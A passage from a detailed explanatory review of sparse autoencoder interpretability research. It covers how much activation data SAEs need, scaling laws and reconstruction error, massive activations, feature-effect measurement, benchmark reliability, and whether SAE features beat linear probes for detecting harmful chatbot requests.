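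Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active features per token on average. They used four dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to 131,000 features, and three training lengths. For each combination of size and length, they trained one SAE on activations that never repeated and seven on smaller sets that were reused, the smallest of them 128 times.

With 16,000 features and 128 million training tokens, explained variance was 0.58 when training reused a set of 1 million distinct activations, and 0.64 when no activations were repeated. Explained variance rose quickly as the set grew, then levelled off. The table gives the smallest tested set that came within 0.005 of the best result, with the saving in storage in brackets.

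| Features | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) | 0.653 |
| 32k | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) | 0.681 |
| 64k | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) | 0.703 |
| 128k | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) | 0.720 |

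At the longest training length, 1.28 billion tokens, the number of distinct activations required doubles each time the dictionary size doubles, staying at about 1,200 per feature. Doubling the training length from 640 million tokens to 1.28 billion did not change the number required for the three smaller dictionaries, but doubled it for the largest, which may need even more with longer training.

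For the largest dictionary, the one in the Llama example, storage would fall from 10.5 terabytes to 1.3. The researcher would also run the language model on only an eighth as many tokens, which would cut total compute by a little under half. For the smallest dictionary, storage would fall to 164 gigabytes and compute by almost 90%, since running the language model accounts for most of its compute. These compute figures are calculations, because Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

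The savings of 8 to 64 times depend on the tolerance. With 640 million training tokens, the largest dictionary needed 160 million distinct activations to come within 0.0025 of the best result, a storage saving of 4 times, but only 40 million to come within 0.01, a saving of 16 times. Each combination in the main experiment was run only once, so the differences between neighbouring set sizes may partly reflect chance.

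Explained variance also levelled off in two other layers of Llama and in three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. With 32,000 features and 640 million training tokens, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all needed 40 million distinct activations. Python code also required 40 million, and mathematical text required 80 million.

### A formula for repeated data

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula to the results so that researchers can estimate how much data to store. It first converts repeated activations into an equivalent number of new ones. If U is the number of distinct activations and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, the *effective number* is

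N = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When R is much smaller than R*, a repeated activation is worth nearly as much as a new one. When R is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing. Explained variance is then

0.760 − 0.328 × D^(−0.486) − 0.440 × N^(−0.477)

The published values match the results when D is the dictionary size in thousands and N is in millions. The first term is the ceiling for an unlimited dictionary and unlimited data, the second is the loss from too few features, and the third is the loss from too little data. R* is 103.3 × D^(−0.526), or about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest, so larger dictionaries benefit less from repeats.

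For the largest dictionary, training on 160 million activations eight times each is equivalent to training on about 910 million distinct activations. The formula predicts that explained variance will be only 0.003 lower than with 1.28 billion distinct activations. Training on 10 million activations 128 times each is equivalent to using about 90 million distinct ones, and the predicted drop is 0.037.

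The formula's typical error on the 96 SAEs was 0.005, as large as the tolerance in the table. A version fitted only to the shortest and longest training lengths predicted results for the middle length with an error of 0.003. Another version, fitted to the three smaller dictionaries, predicted results for the largest one well at 1.28 billion tokens but less well at shorter lengths, where that dictionary was undertrained. The formula's constants apply to one layer and one level of sparsity, so a researcher with a different model would need a few trial runs to re-estimate them.

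### The chance that a rare concept never appears

Repeating activations cannot teach an SAE a concept that is missing from all of them. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens. Each activation lacks it with probability 1 − p, so if the activations are independent, the chance that all U of them lack it is

(1 − p)^U ≈ e^(−pU)

For a concept that occurs on 1 token in 100 million, p is 10⁻⁸.

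| Distinct activations | Expected occurrences | Chance that the concept never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion | 12.8 | 0.0003% |
| 160 million | 1.6 | 20% |
| 20 million | 0.2 | 82% |

A text that mentions a rare subject once often mentions it again, so real activations are not independent. If this concept always came in groups of ten tokens, the chance of missing it would be about 85% with 160 million activations and 28% with 1.28 billion.

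Explained variance would barely change if the SAE lost this concept. If the concept accounts for a tenth of the variation on the tokens where it occurs, losing it entirely would lower explained variance by about one part in a billion. An SAE could lose 5 million such concepts before the drop reached the tolerance of 0.005. Koriagin and colleagues also measured explained variance on only a million held-out tokens, and there is a 99% chance that this concept appears on none of them. Explained variance could therefore plateau even if the SAE had lost rare concepts.

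It is less clear whether the smaller sets cause such losses. By the frequency rule, a dictionary of 131,072 features would have few features for concepts much rarer than 1 token in 131,072, however much data it is trained on. A concept at that limit would almost certainly be present in a set of 160 million activations, occurring about 1,200 times. For most rarer concepts, dictionary size is a tighter limit than the size of the stored set.

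The rule describes an average, but real dictionaries have some much rarer features. In Song and colleagues' dictionary of 16,384 features, some were active on at most 2.4 tokens per million. Such a feature would have fewer than 50 examples among 20 million activations, compared with up to about 3,000 among 1.28 billion. These rare features were the least likely to reappear in another training run, and having fewer distinct examples would probably not improve that.

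The tolerance also allows the SAE to lose concepts within its dictionary's normal range. If concepts at the limit of 1 in 131,072 again each account for a tenth of the variation where they occur, the SAE could lose about 6,500 of them, or 5% of its dictionary, and still count as having reached the plateau.

Koriagin and colleagues checked some other measures on 24 of the SAEs, all trained on 640 million tokens. The accuracy of classifiers built on the features barely changed with the number of distinct activations. Label scores stayed high, but needed two to four times as many distinct activations as explained variance did to come close to their best. In the two larger dictionaries tested, absorption got worse as the number of distinct activations rose.

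None of these tests measures rare concepts separately. A direct test would be to train one SAE on a small repeated set and another on a complete one, then check both for features that match words of known frequency, as Templeton and colleagues did with chemical elements and cities. Until someone runs this test, a researcher looking for a rare concept has good reason to store more data than the plateau suggests is needed, or to add text that contains the concept.

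## How faithfully the features reproduce the model's behaviour, and what more training buys

Explained variance measures how closely an SAE's reconstruction matches the original activation, but not how much the errors affect the language model's predictions. To test that, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. If the predictions barely change, the reconstruction has kept most of what the later layers use.

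### Loss recovered

The usual score for this test is *loss recovered*. The loss is the language model's average −log(probability of the correct next token). Researchers measure it with the original activation, with the reconstruction, and with the activation set to zero.

loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.2, and deletion raises it to 12.0. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98%, but the model's perplexity rises 22%, from 7.4 to 9.0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

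The score is high mainly because deleting the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers have computed, raises the loss to 12. That is worse than guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens. If the SAE instead covered a single component whose deletion raised the loss only to 3.0, the same reconstruction loss of 2.2 would score 80%. Scores from different places in a model are therefore not comparable.

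Gao and colleagues object to the measure for this reason. Their 16-million-feature SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, yet GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer the compute comparison, which is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires knowing how the loss of similar language models falls with training compute, and outside researchers seldom know this.

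### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs, as a share of the variation in activations:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. At C = 0.00001 the formula gives an error of 0.24, and ten times as much compute lowers it to 0.21. More compute reduces only the part of the error above 0.09, and halving that part takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

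A second formula describes SAEs trained until they stopped improving, and its floor depends on the number of active features. Its constants imply that even an unlimited dictionary would leave an error of about 0.20 with 32 active features per token and 0.18 with 128. The two formulas give different floors, and both extrapolate far beyond any SAE the researchers trained. The evidence that some floor exists is stronger, because including one substantially improved both fits. Gao and colleagues suggest as one explanation that activations contain unstructured noise, which a sum of a few directions cannot reproduce efficiently.

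When the researchers enlarged the dictionary but kept the number of active features fixed, the reconstruction error fell smoothly, and so did the damage to GPT-2's predictions. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### The error that a larger dictionary leaves

If the remaining error consisted only of rare concepts, a large enough dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give reasons to doubt this. "Dark matter" is their name for everything an SAE fails to reconstruct. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation and tested it on activations they had not used for fitting. This splits every activation into three parts:

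activation = reconstruction + linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the part the map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. Across public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. The errors are therefore far from random, and the researchers infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space. Small and large SAEs also tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly.

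As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B when L0 was constant, and it fell somewhat in other layers. The claim that the nonlinear error would stay constant at any dictionary size is an extrapolation.

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind of error to check whether the nonlinear error consists of concepts the original SAE had yet to learn. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other kind, and its labels scored about 5 percentage points lower. These differences are evidence against unlearned concepts, but they are small. Part of the nonlinear error may also come from the original SAE itself, because its encoder is nonlinear and the error depends on its output.

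Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise. A slower method for choosing feature values lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier components of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear part.

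### A few huge activations

Some language models produce *massive activations*, which are far larger than the other values and appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often including the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. An SAE can therefore get an excellent score by reconstructing this direction well, even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

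If w is the main direction's share of the variation and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

error on everything else ≈ total error / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the main direction accounts for 97% of the variation (w = 0.97). The researchers' SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variation, so they missed about 0.4% / 0.03, or 13%, of the variation outside the main direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

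This affects some public dictionaries much more than others. Outside the main direction, the typical error was 2.1 times the total error in Google's Gemma 3 collection and about 99 times in Alibaba's Qwen Scope. Leaving out the most extreme 0.8% of activations lowered Qwen Scope's ratio to about 1.03, so the high figure largely reflects inputs that its developers had excluded from training. In the older Gemma 2 collection, the ratio was already close to 1. Readers therefore learn little from an explained variance above 99% unless they know how the researchers treated extreme values.

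Massive activations also distort tests that delete one feature at a time. Suppose the main direction is horizontal and the activation is (6, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it at a value of 6. So can two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a value of 5, because their vertical parts cancel. Deleting the second of these leaves (3, 4), which has a large vertical part that the original lacked. The model's predictions may then get much worse, so the deleted feature looks important even though it only helped to cancel the other.

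TopK does not favour the single feature as long as there is room for both, so different training runs learn different combinations. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of their GPT-2 SAEs by how much deleting each one raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second run, compared with 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In four models, deleting only the part of each top feature that lay outside the main direction raised the loss by 88% to 100% as much as deleting the whole feature, as the cancellation account predicts.

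An L1 penalty favours the single feature because the penalty is then 6 instead of 10. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty did not have the problem, and adding a small penalty of this kind to TopK largely removed it in GPT-2.

The researchers' main remedy is to subtract the main direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error on the rest of the reconstruction also fell, by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested. For an existing SAE, excluding features that partly align with the main direction from the ranking gave similar matching rates without retraining. Gemma 2 models were barely affected to begin with. The SAEs tested were small, with 3,072 features for GPT-2, but the errors in the public collections show that larger SAEs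 have the reconstruction problem too.

### Activity and effect

Even without massive activations, a feature's activity is poor evidence of its effect on the model. The two main ways to measure the effect are steering and *ablation*, which sets the feature's value to zero wherever it is active.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made an early comparison using GPT-2 and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They built a reference dictionary by hand from the names and their order in each sentence. They then tested whether the reconstructions were enough for the task, whether the model needed the part they captured, and whether swapping a few features could change the answer. The SAEs had interpretable features for the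 task, but editing them controlled the answer less well than editing the features in the reference dictionary. Changing the answer took fewer edits with SAEs trained on sentences from the task than with SAEs trained on general text.

Activity inside a model can predict the output without affecting it. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal on ordinary text, but only the second affects the output. The first then predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does not change the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, observations of ordinary text cannot determine the effect of moving activations in a direction in which they never varied on that text.

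In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. One method ranks features by how their activity relates to the answer. Ablating its top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was only a quarter the size of the first.

Guo and colleagues instead estimate the effect from the gradient of the output, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation:

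estimated effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The researchers tested the gradient estimate on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one public SAE. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear fit to the feature's activity was right in only 17% to 35% of cases.

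The second result looks surprisingly low, since random guessing would get about half of these right. One reason is that a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. The linear fit used only the feature's activity at the last token, and many features were active only on earlier tokens, so it predicted no effect for them. Versions that averaged activity over all positions mostly fixed this but still overestimated the effects.

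The gradient is accurate only for small changes, so it becomes unreliable for strong steering. It worked well up to about the highest value a feature normally reaches. At five times that value, the estimate was off by more than half for most features. Within these limits, using the gradient to choose features for an intervention takes little compute. Ablating sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation in every model and task. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that selecting features by their effect on the output greatly improved steering.

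### Features that match but never activate

A feature can also point in the right direction yet never activate on its concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested for this in a small artificial model that compressed 32 true features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal compared an excellent TopK SAE with four active features per input and a degraded one with 13. For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring sign, and gave the model inputs containing only that true feature. Bal called an SAE feature *causally inert* if it never activated on those inputs, because ablating it then changes nothing.

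In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 closest features (77%) were inert, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in the excellent one. The paper's summary describes these 17 as having passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But in the detailed results only one of them passed, so the 77% mostly reflects poor matches. Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over numerical rounding. The degraded SAE turned out much better, and three of its 18 matches above 0.90 (17%) were inert. The excellent SAE again had two inert features out of 22.

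The inert features in the repeated experiment all had the same cause. When two concepts lie at opposite ends of one axis, like French text and computer code in the earlier example, an SAE may learn a single feature that points towards French. A matching rule that ignores sign also matches this feature to code almost perfectly, but the feature never activates on code because ReLU sets negative values to zero. If the rule had taken sign into account, code would have counted as missing from the dictionary.

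Such a feature can promote code even though it is useless for detecting it. When Bal forced the shared features to negative values, the intended output rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. "Causally inert" is too broad a name for these features, because they fail the ablation test but work very well for steering. Monitoring a concept requires checking that its feature activates, and steering requires testing the intervention itself.

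The evidence from a real model is limited. Bal looked for 83 concepts in a public SAE for GPT-2, using a lower matching standard of 0.5 because the concepts' directions were only estimates. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features was inert. With so few matches, the true share of inert features among them could be from under 1% to nearly 60%. The low number of matches may be more informative, though poor estimates of the directions could also explain it. One SAE feature was the closest feature to eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

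### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested whether more training data improves reconstruction and the features themselves. They used ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 features. They trained on either a full stream of 500 million activations or a random 1%, 5% or 10% of it (5, 25 or 50 million).

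They scored the SAEs with SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests. Four of these intervene on features:

- *RAVEL* tries to change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing its other attributes.
- *Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)* deletes the features most associated with one category and checks whether classifiers for the other categories still work.
- *Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)* starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender in place of profession, and deletes features to remove the cue's influence.
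- *Unlearning* suppresses features to remove knowledge of one subject while preserving the rest.

The table gives results for one BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features and an L0 of about 80. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Measure | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Label score | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
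| Probing with one feature | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| TPP | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| SCR | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

Loss recovered was close to its best value after 5 million tokens, and the researchers conclude that SAEs learn most of what they need for reconstruction early in training. The scale of this measure makes later gains look small, but the unrecovered share fell from 2.1% to 1.3% between the smallest and largest training budgets, so the extra data removed more than a third of the remaining damage to the model's predictions. Most of that gain came by 25 million tokens. In several ReLU SAEs for Pythia-160M, loss recovered was lower at 500 million tokens than at 25 million.

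None of the four intervention measures rose steadily with more training. The average RAVEL score across all the Gemma BatchTopK SAEs was 0.024 higher at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, a statistically significant gain. Between 25 million and 500 million tokens, the gain was only 0.007 and could easily be due to chance. The ReLU SAEs followed the same pattern, but none of their gains was significant.

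Absorption got worse with more training data. The ReLU SAEs for Gemma scored 0.098 lower on absorption at 500 million tokens than at 5 million (higher is better). Koriagin and colleagues had seen a similar trend in their larger dictionaries.

The features changed much more than the scores. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's method of pairing features to compare each SAE with its counterpart trained on 500 million tokens. A feature is a *strict match* if it has the same partner whether features are paired by encoder or decoder direction, with a similarity above 0.7 in both cases.

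| Model and SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

Many more features match under a looser standard, which requires only the same partner in both pairings. At 5 million tokens, 67% of the features in Gemma's BatchTopK SAE met this standard, but only 2% were strict matches. Meeting the looser standard is weak evidence that two features represent the same concept. In one pair with middling similarity, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions and code, whereas a pair with high similarity had nearly identical labels about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

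These percentages measure agreement with one SAE, not correctness. The study did not compare two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens from different starting weights, so the highest achievable figure is unknown. For Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features met a similar standard of agreement between two training runs on identical data, which suggests that the highest figure may be well below 100%.

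The runs also seem to have shared their starting weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be unlikely. Runs with different starting weights might therefore agree less than those in the table.

The effect of training length is also unclear. According to the paper, the number of training steps was fixed and each selected activation was used once. These cannot both be true, because 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches of 2,048, while 500 million fill about 244,000. If the runs with fewer activations had fewer steps, some of the improvement in matching came from longer training, not from more varied data.

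Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the total amount of data grows, the features learned by an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converge to those learned by an SAE trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that only one dictionary achieves it. In practice, separate training runs on identical data produce different features, which suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails.

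The researchers also tried choosing activations for variety, by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already selected. Label scores were higher than with random samples of the same size in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. These SAEs also had fewer active features; in the BatchTopK example, L0 fell from 80 to 51 at the smallest budget. Sparser SAEs in the same study generally had higher label scores and worse reconstruction, so the difference in sparsity may explain much of the result.

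### Two unreliable measures

The lack of a steady trend could mean that more data does not improve a feature's effects, or that the tests cannot detect the improvement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) had audited most of these measures in May. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and compared some scores with the correct answers on artificial data.

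TPP and SCR failed as measures of SAE quality. When the tests deleted 500 features, both scores fell as training progressed, so an almost untrained SAE scored higher than a finished one. SCR also fell during training for two of four SAEs when the test deleted only ten features. On artificial data, SAEs that had recovered the true features better got lower SCR scores when the test deleted many features.

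The noise was also large. For each measure, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Score of one public SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

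Ghosh and colleagues deleted 20 features for SCR and TPP, so these thresholds are only a rough guide to their results. By that guide, the TPP and SCR differences in the BatchTopK example are well within the noise.

Larger changes in these scores are also hard to interpret. In one BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B, SCR fell from 0.273 at 5 million tokens to −0.012 at 500 million. The extra training may have made the SAE much worse for this purpose, but if SCR tends to fall as training progresses, the SAE may have improved despite the lower score. Likewise, the stable TPP scores on Gemma are not evidence that 5 million tokens are enough.

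RAVEL is the most informative of the intervention measures in the study. Its score barely changes when the test is repeated, and in Chanin's audit it was one of the few measures that could detect small differences between SAE variants. The modest gain in RAVEL up to 25 million tokens is therefore more credible than any trend in TPP or SCR. However, the study has RAVEL scores only for Gemma, because SAEBench does not support RAVEL for the other two models. Chanin did not audit unlearning.

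### What data and compute improve

The evidence for improvement is strongest for reconstruction accuracy and for the model's predictions when it runs on the reconstructed activations. Larger dictionaries and more compute reduce the error on both measures, but the gains slowly diminish and there is probably a limit below which the error won't fall. More data also helps, though dictionaries of up to 65,536 features get most of the benefit from the first tens of millions of tokens, and larger ones need more. Because both measures are averages, they would not reveal the loss of rare concepts.

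More data, perhaps together with longer training, also makes features more similar to those of a fully trained SAE. This similarity was still increasing at 50 million tokens, long after loss recovered had levelled off. A researcher who wants only a good reconstruction can therefore stop training much earlier than one who wants to make claims about individual features.

The evidence on the effects of single features is weaker and mixed. Gao and colleagues found that ablating a feature in GPT-2 changed fewer of the model's next-token scores when the dictionary was larger, except when very many features were active at once. A narrow effect is easier to interpret, but it may not match the feature's label. Scores on RAVEL improved slightly with more data, but not clearly beyond 25 million tokens. The results on TPP and SCR are inconclusive.

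Scaling up has not been shown to reduce some faults, and it often made absorption worse. As dictionaries grew, the nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same in middle layers. Doubling the dictionary did not stop GPT-2's features from splitting up the main direction. Subtracting that direction before training helped the affected features more and required almost no extra computation.

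## Choosing between a sparse autoencoder and other tools

Suppose a company wants to know when someone asks its chatbot for help with something harmful. It has already named the concept and can collect examples of it. Training an SAE uses neither the name nor the examples, while simpler tools can learn from the examples directly.

### Four ways to detect a known concept

The company could search a dictionary's labels for something like "harmful request" and raise an alarm whenever the matching feature is active. It could also use its examples to choose a few SAE features and train a classifier on their values, in which case the labels no longer matter. A third option is a linear probe on the raw activation x, which computes

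score = w · x + b

Training adjusts w and b so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so w and b together contain 3,585 numbers to fit. The company could also train an SAE on its own chat transcripts, so that concepts rare on the web but common in chat might get their own features.

| Method | Data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
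| Searching labels | A labelled dictionary, and examples to check the feature | The label is wrong, the feature misses some cases, or no such feature exists |
| Classifier on SAE features | A dictionary and labelled examples | The SAE has lost part of the concept |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | The probe learns an accidental difference between the two sets |
| SAE trained on the domain | Much unlabelled text, then labels or examples to find the feature | The new dictionary still has no clean feature for the concept |

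Searching labels saves less work than it seems to. Audits have found fault with roughly 40% to 55% of features or their labels, so the company still has to test the feature on examples. If it has enough examples for a proper test, it can usually train a probe as well. The two detectors take about the same compute to run, since a single feature with a fixed threshold, like a probe, needs just one multiplication per dimension.

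### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared all of these methods except the label search. They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns than a probe that can use the whole activation.

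The training set contained harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. The set also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used other datasets, two jailbreaks that were absent from training, and new types of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the final test 3,850.

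A linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in its training data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

No single SAE feature fit even the training prompts well. A classifier using about 20 features fit them well and also handled new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where the researchers had predicted it would do better.

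Part of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it would rank about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe.

Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of several other causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. If it is, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as the relevant concepts, in which case limiting a classifier to a few features does not steer it towards the right ones.

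After this test, the team gave lower priority to research on SAEs themselves, though the researchers stress that the result alone would not have been enough to justify this. Other groups had reported poor results for SAEs in probing, unlearning and steering, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes were better at detecting deceptive behaviour. Most of the successes with SAEs were on narrow or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and the team released its large Gemma 3 collection later that year. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems where the team could measure its progress.

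### Few examples, wrong labels and unfamiliar data

The probe in the harmful-intent test had thousands of clean examples to learn from. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classification under four conditions that should suit SAEs better: few examples, far more examples of one class than the other, some wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

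SAE classifiers performed best on some individual datasets, but in a comparison across many datasets, a method that is no better overall will still perform best on some by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built ensembles, which combine several methods, and found that those including SAE classifiers did not consistently outperform those made only of other methods.

According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE classifiers in that study had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, and possibly when data were scarce. They did best on simple datasets where one feature closely matched the concept. One such dataset, CoLA, contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of its labels are wrong, and a single feature classified the sentences about as accurately as the labels did.

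SAEs also seemed promising when the evidence is spread over a long prompt. A classifier can use each feature's highest value in the text, and researchers at Anthropic found that this gave SAEs a slight advantage in detecting requests related to misusing biology. Kantamneni and colleagues matched such results with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. In the harmful-intent test, using the highest value helped little, probably because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn.

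### Objections to the comparisons

Using the same layer for every task may bias the comparison against SAEs. An SAE at one layer may have a clean feature for a concept that is split or missing at another, while a linear probe needs only a direction that separates the examples. Liu and Deng's results for Llama 3.1 8B showed that features differ by layer.

This objection does little to weaken the harmful-intent result. Smith and colleagues chose layer 20 because probing was most reliable there, and the linear probe was so nearly perfect that an SAE at a better layer could at most have matched it. The objection matters more for harder concepts, where a fair test would use validation data to choose the best layer for each method and task. Even then, the user would need an SAE for every layer, whereas training a probe for every layer takes very little compute.

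Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to judging SAEs by the probe results. He argued that even if an SAE separated every activation perfectly into meaningful concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. The experiment would then have tested whether relying on fewer concepts makes classifiers more robust. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse SAE score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

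Marks is right that the results from the sparse classifiers are inconclusive. The probe on the SAE's reconstruction is better evidence. It could use every feature at once and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, so the loss came from the SAE and not from limiting the classifier to a few concepts.

### SAEs trained on text from the domain

Google trained its original SAEs for the chat model on web text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that this put the SAEs at a disadvantage, so they finetuned them on real conversations and also trained new ones from scratch on conversations alone. Both helped by a similar amount, and the finetuned SAEs closed about half of the gap to the linear probe.

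The researchers also tried restarting some features at random before finetuning, in case every feature was already taken, and adding the probe's training prompts to the finetuning text. Neither made a clear difference. Finetuning also recovered little of the information missing from the reconstruction. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the finetuned SAE's reconstruction still scored 0.039 below the one on raw activations.

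Training an SAE on domain text should help most with concepts that are rare elsewhere. If a concept occurs on 1 token in 10 million on the web but 1 in 10,000 in the domain, then by the frequency rule a domain SAE needs about 10,000 alive features to capture it, instead of 10 million. Harmful requests may be too varied to benefit this much. A domain SAE is hard to justify as a detector for a user who has labelled examples, but it may be useful for exploring a specialised field such as medicine.

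### Changing a known concept

The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing its strength. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, c + n and n, where c is the concept's strength and n is unrelated noise. A probe with w = (1, −1) recovers c exactly, because the noise cancels. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also changes the second coordinate, which contains only noise.

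The difference between the average activations of the two sets of examples avoids this problem:

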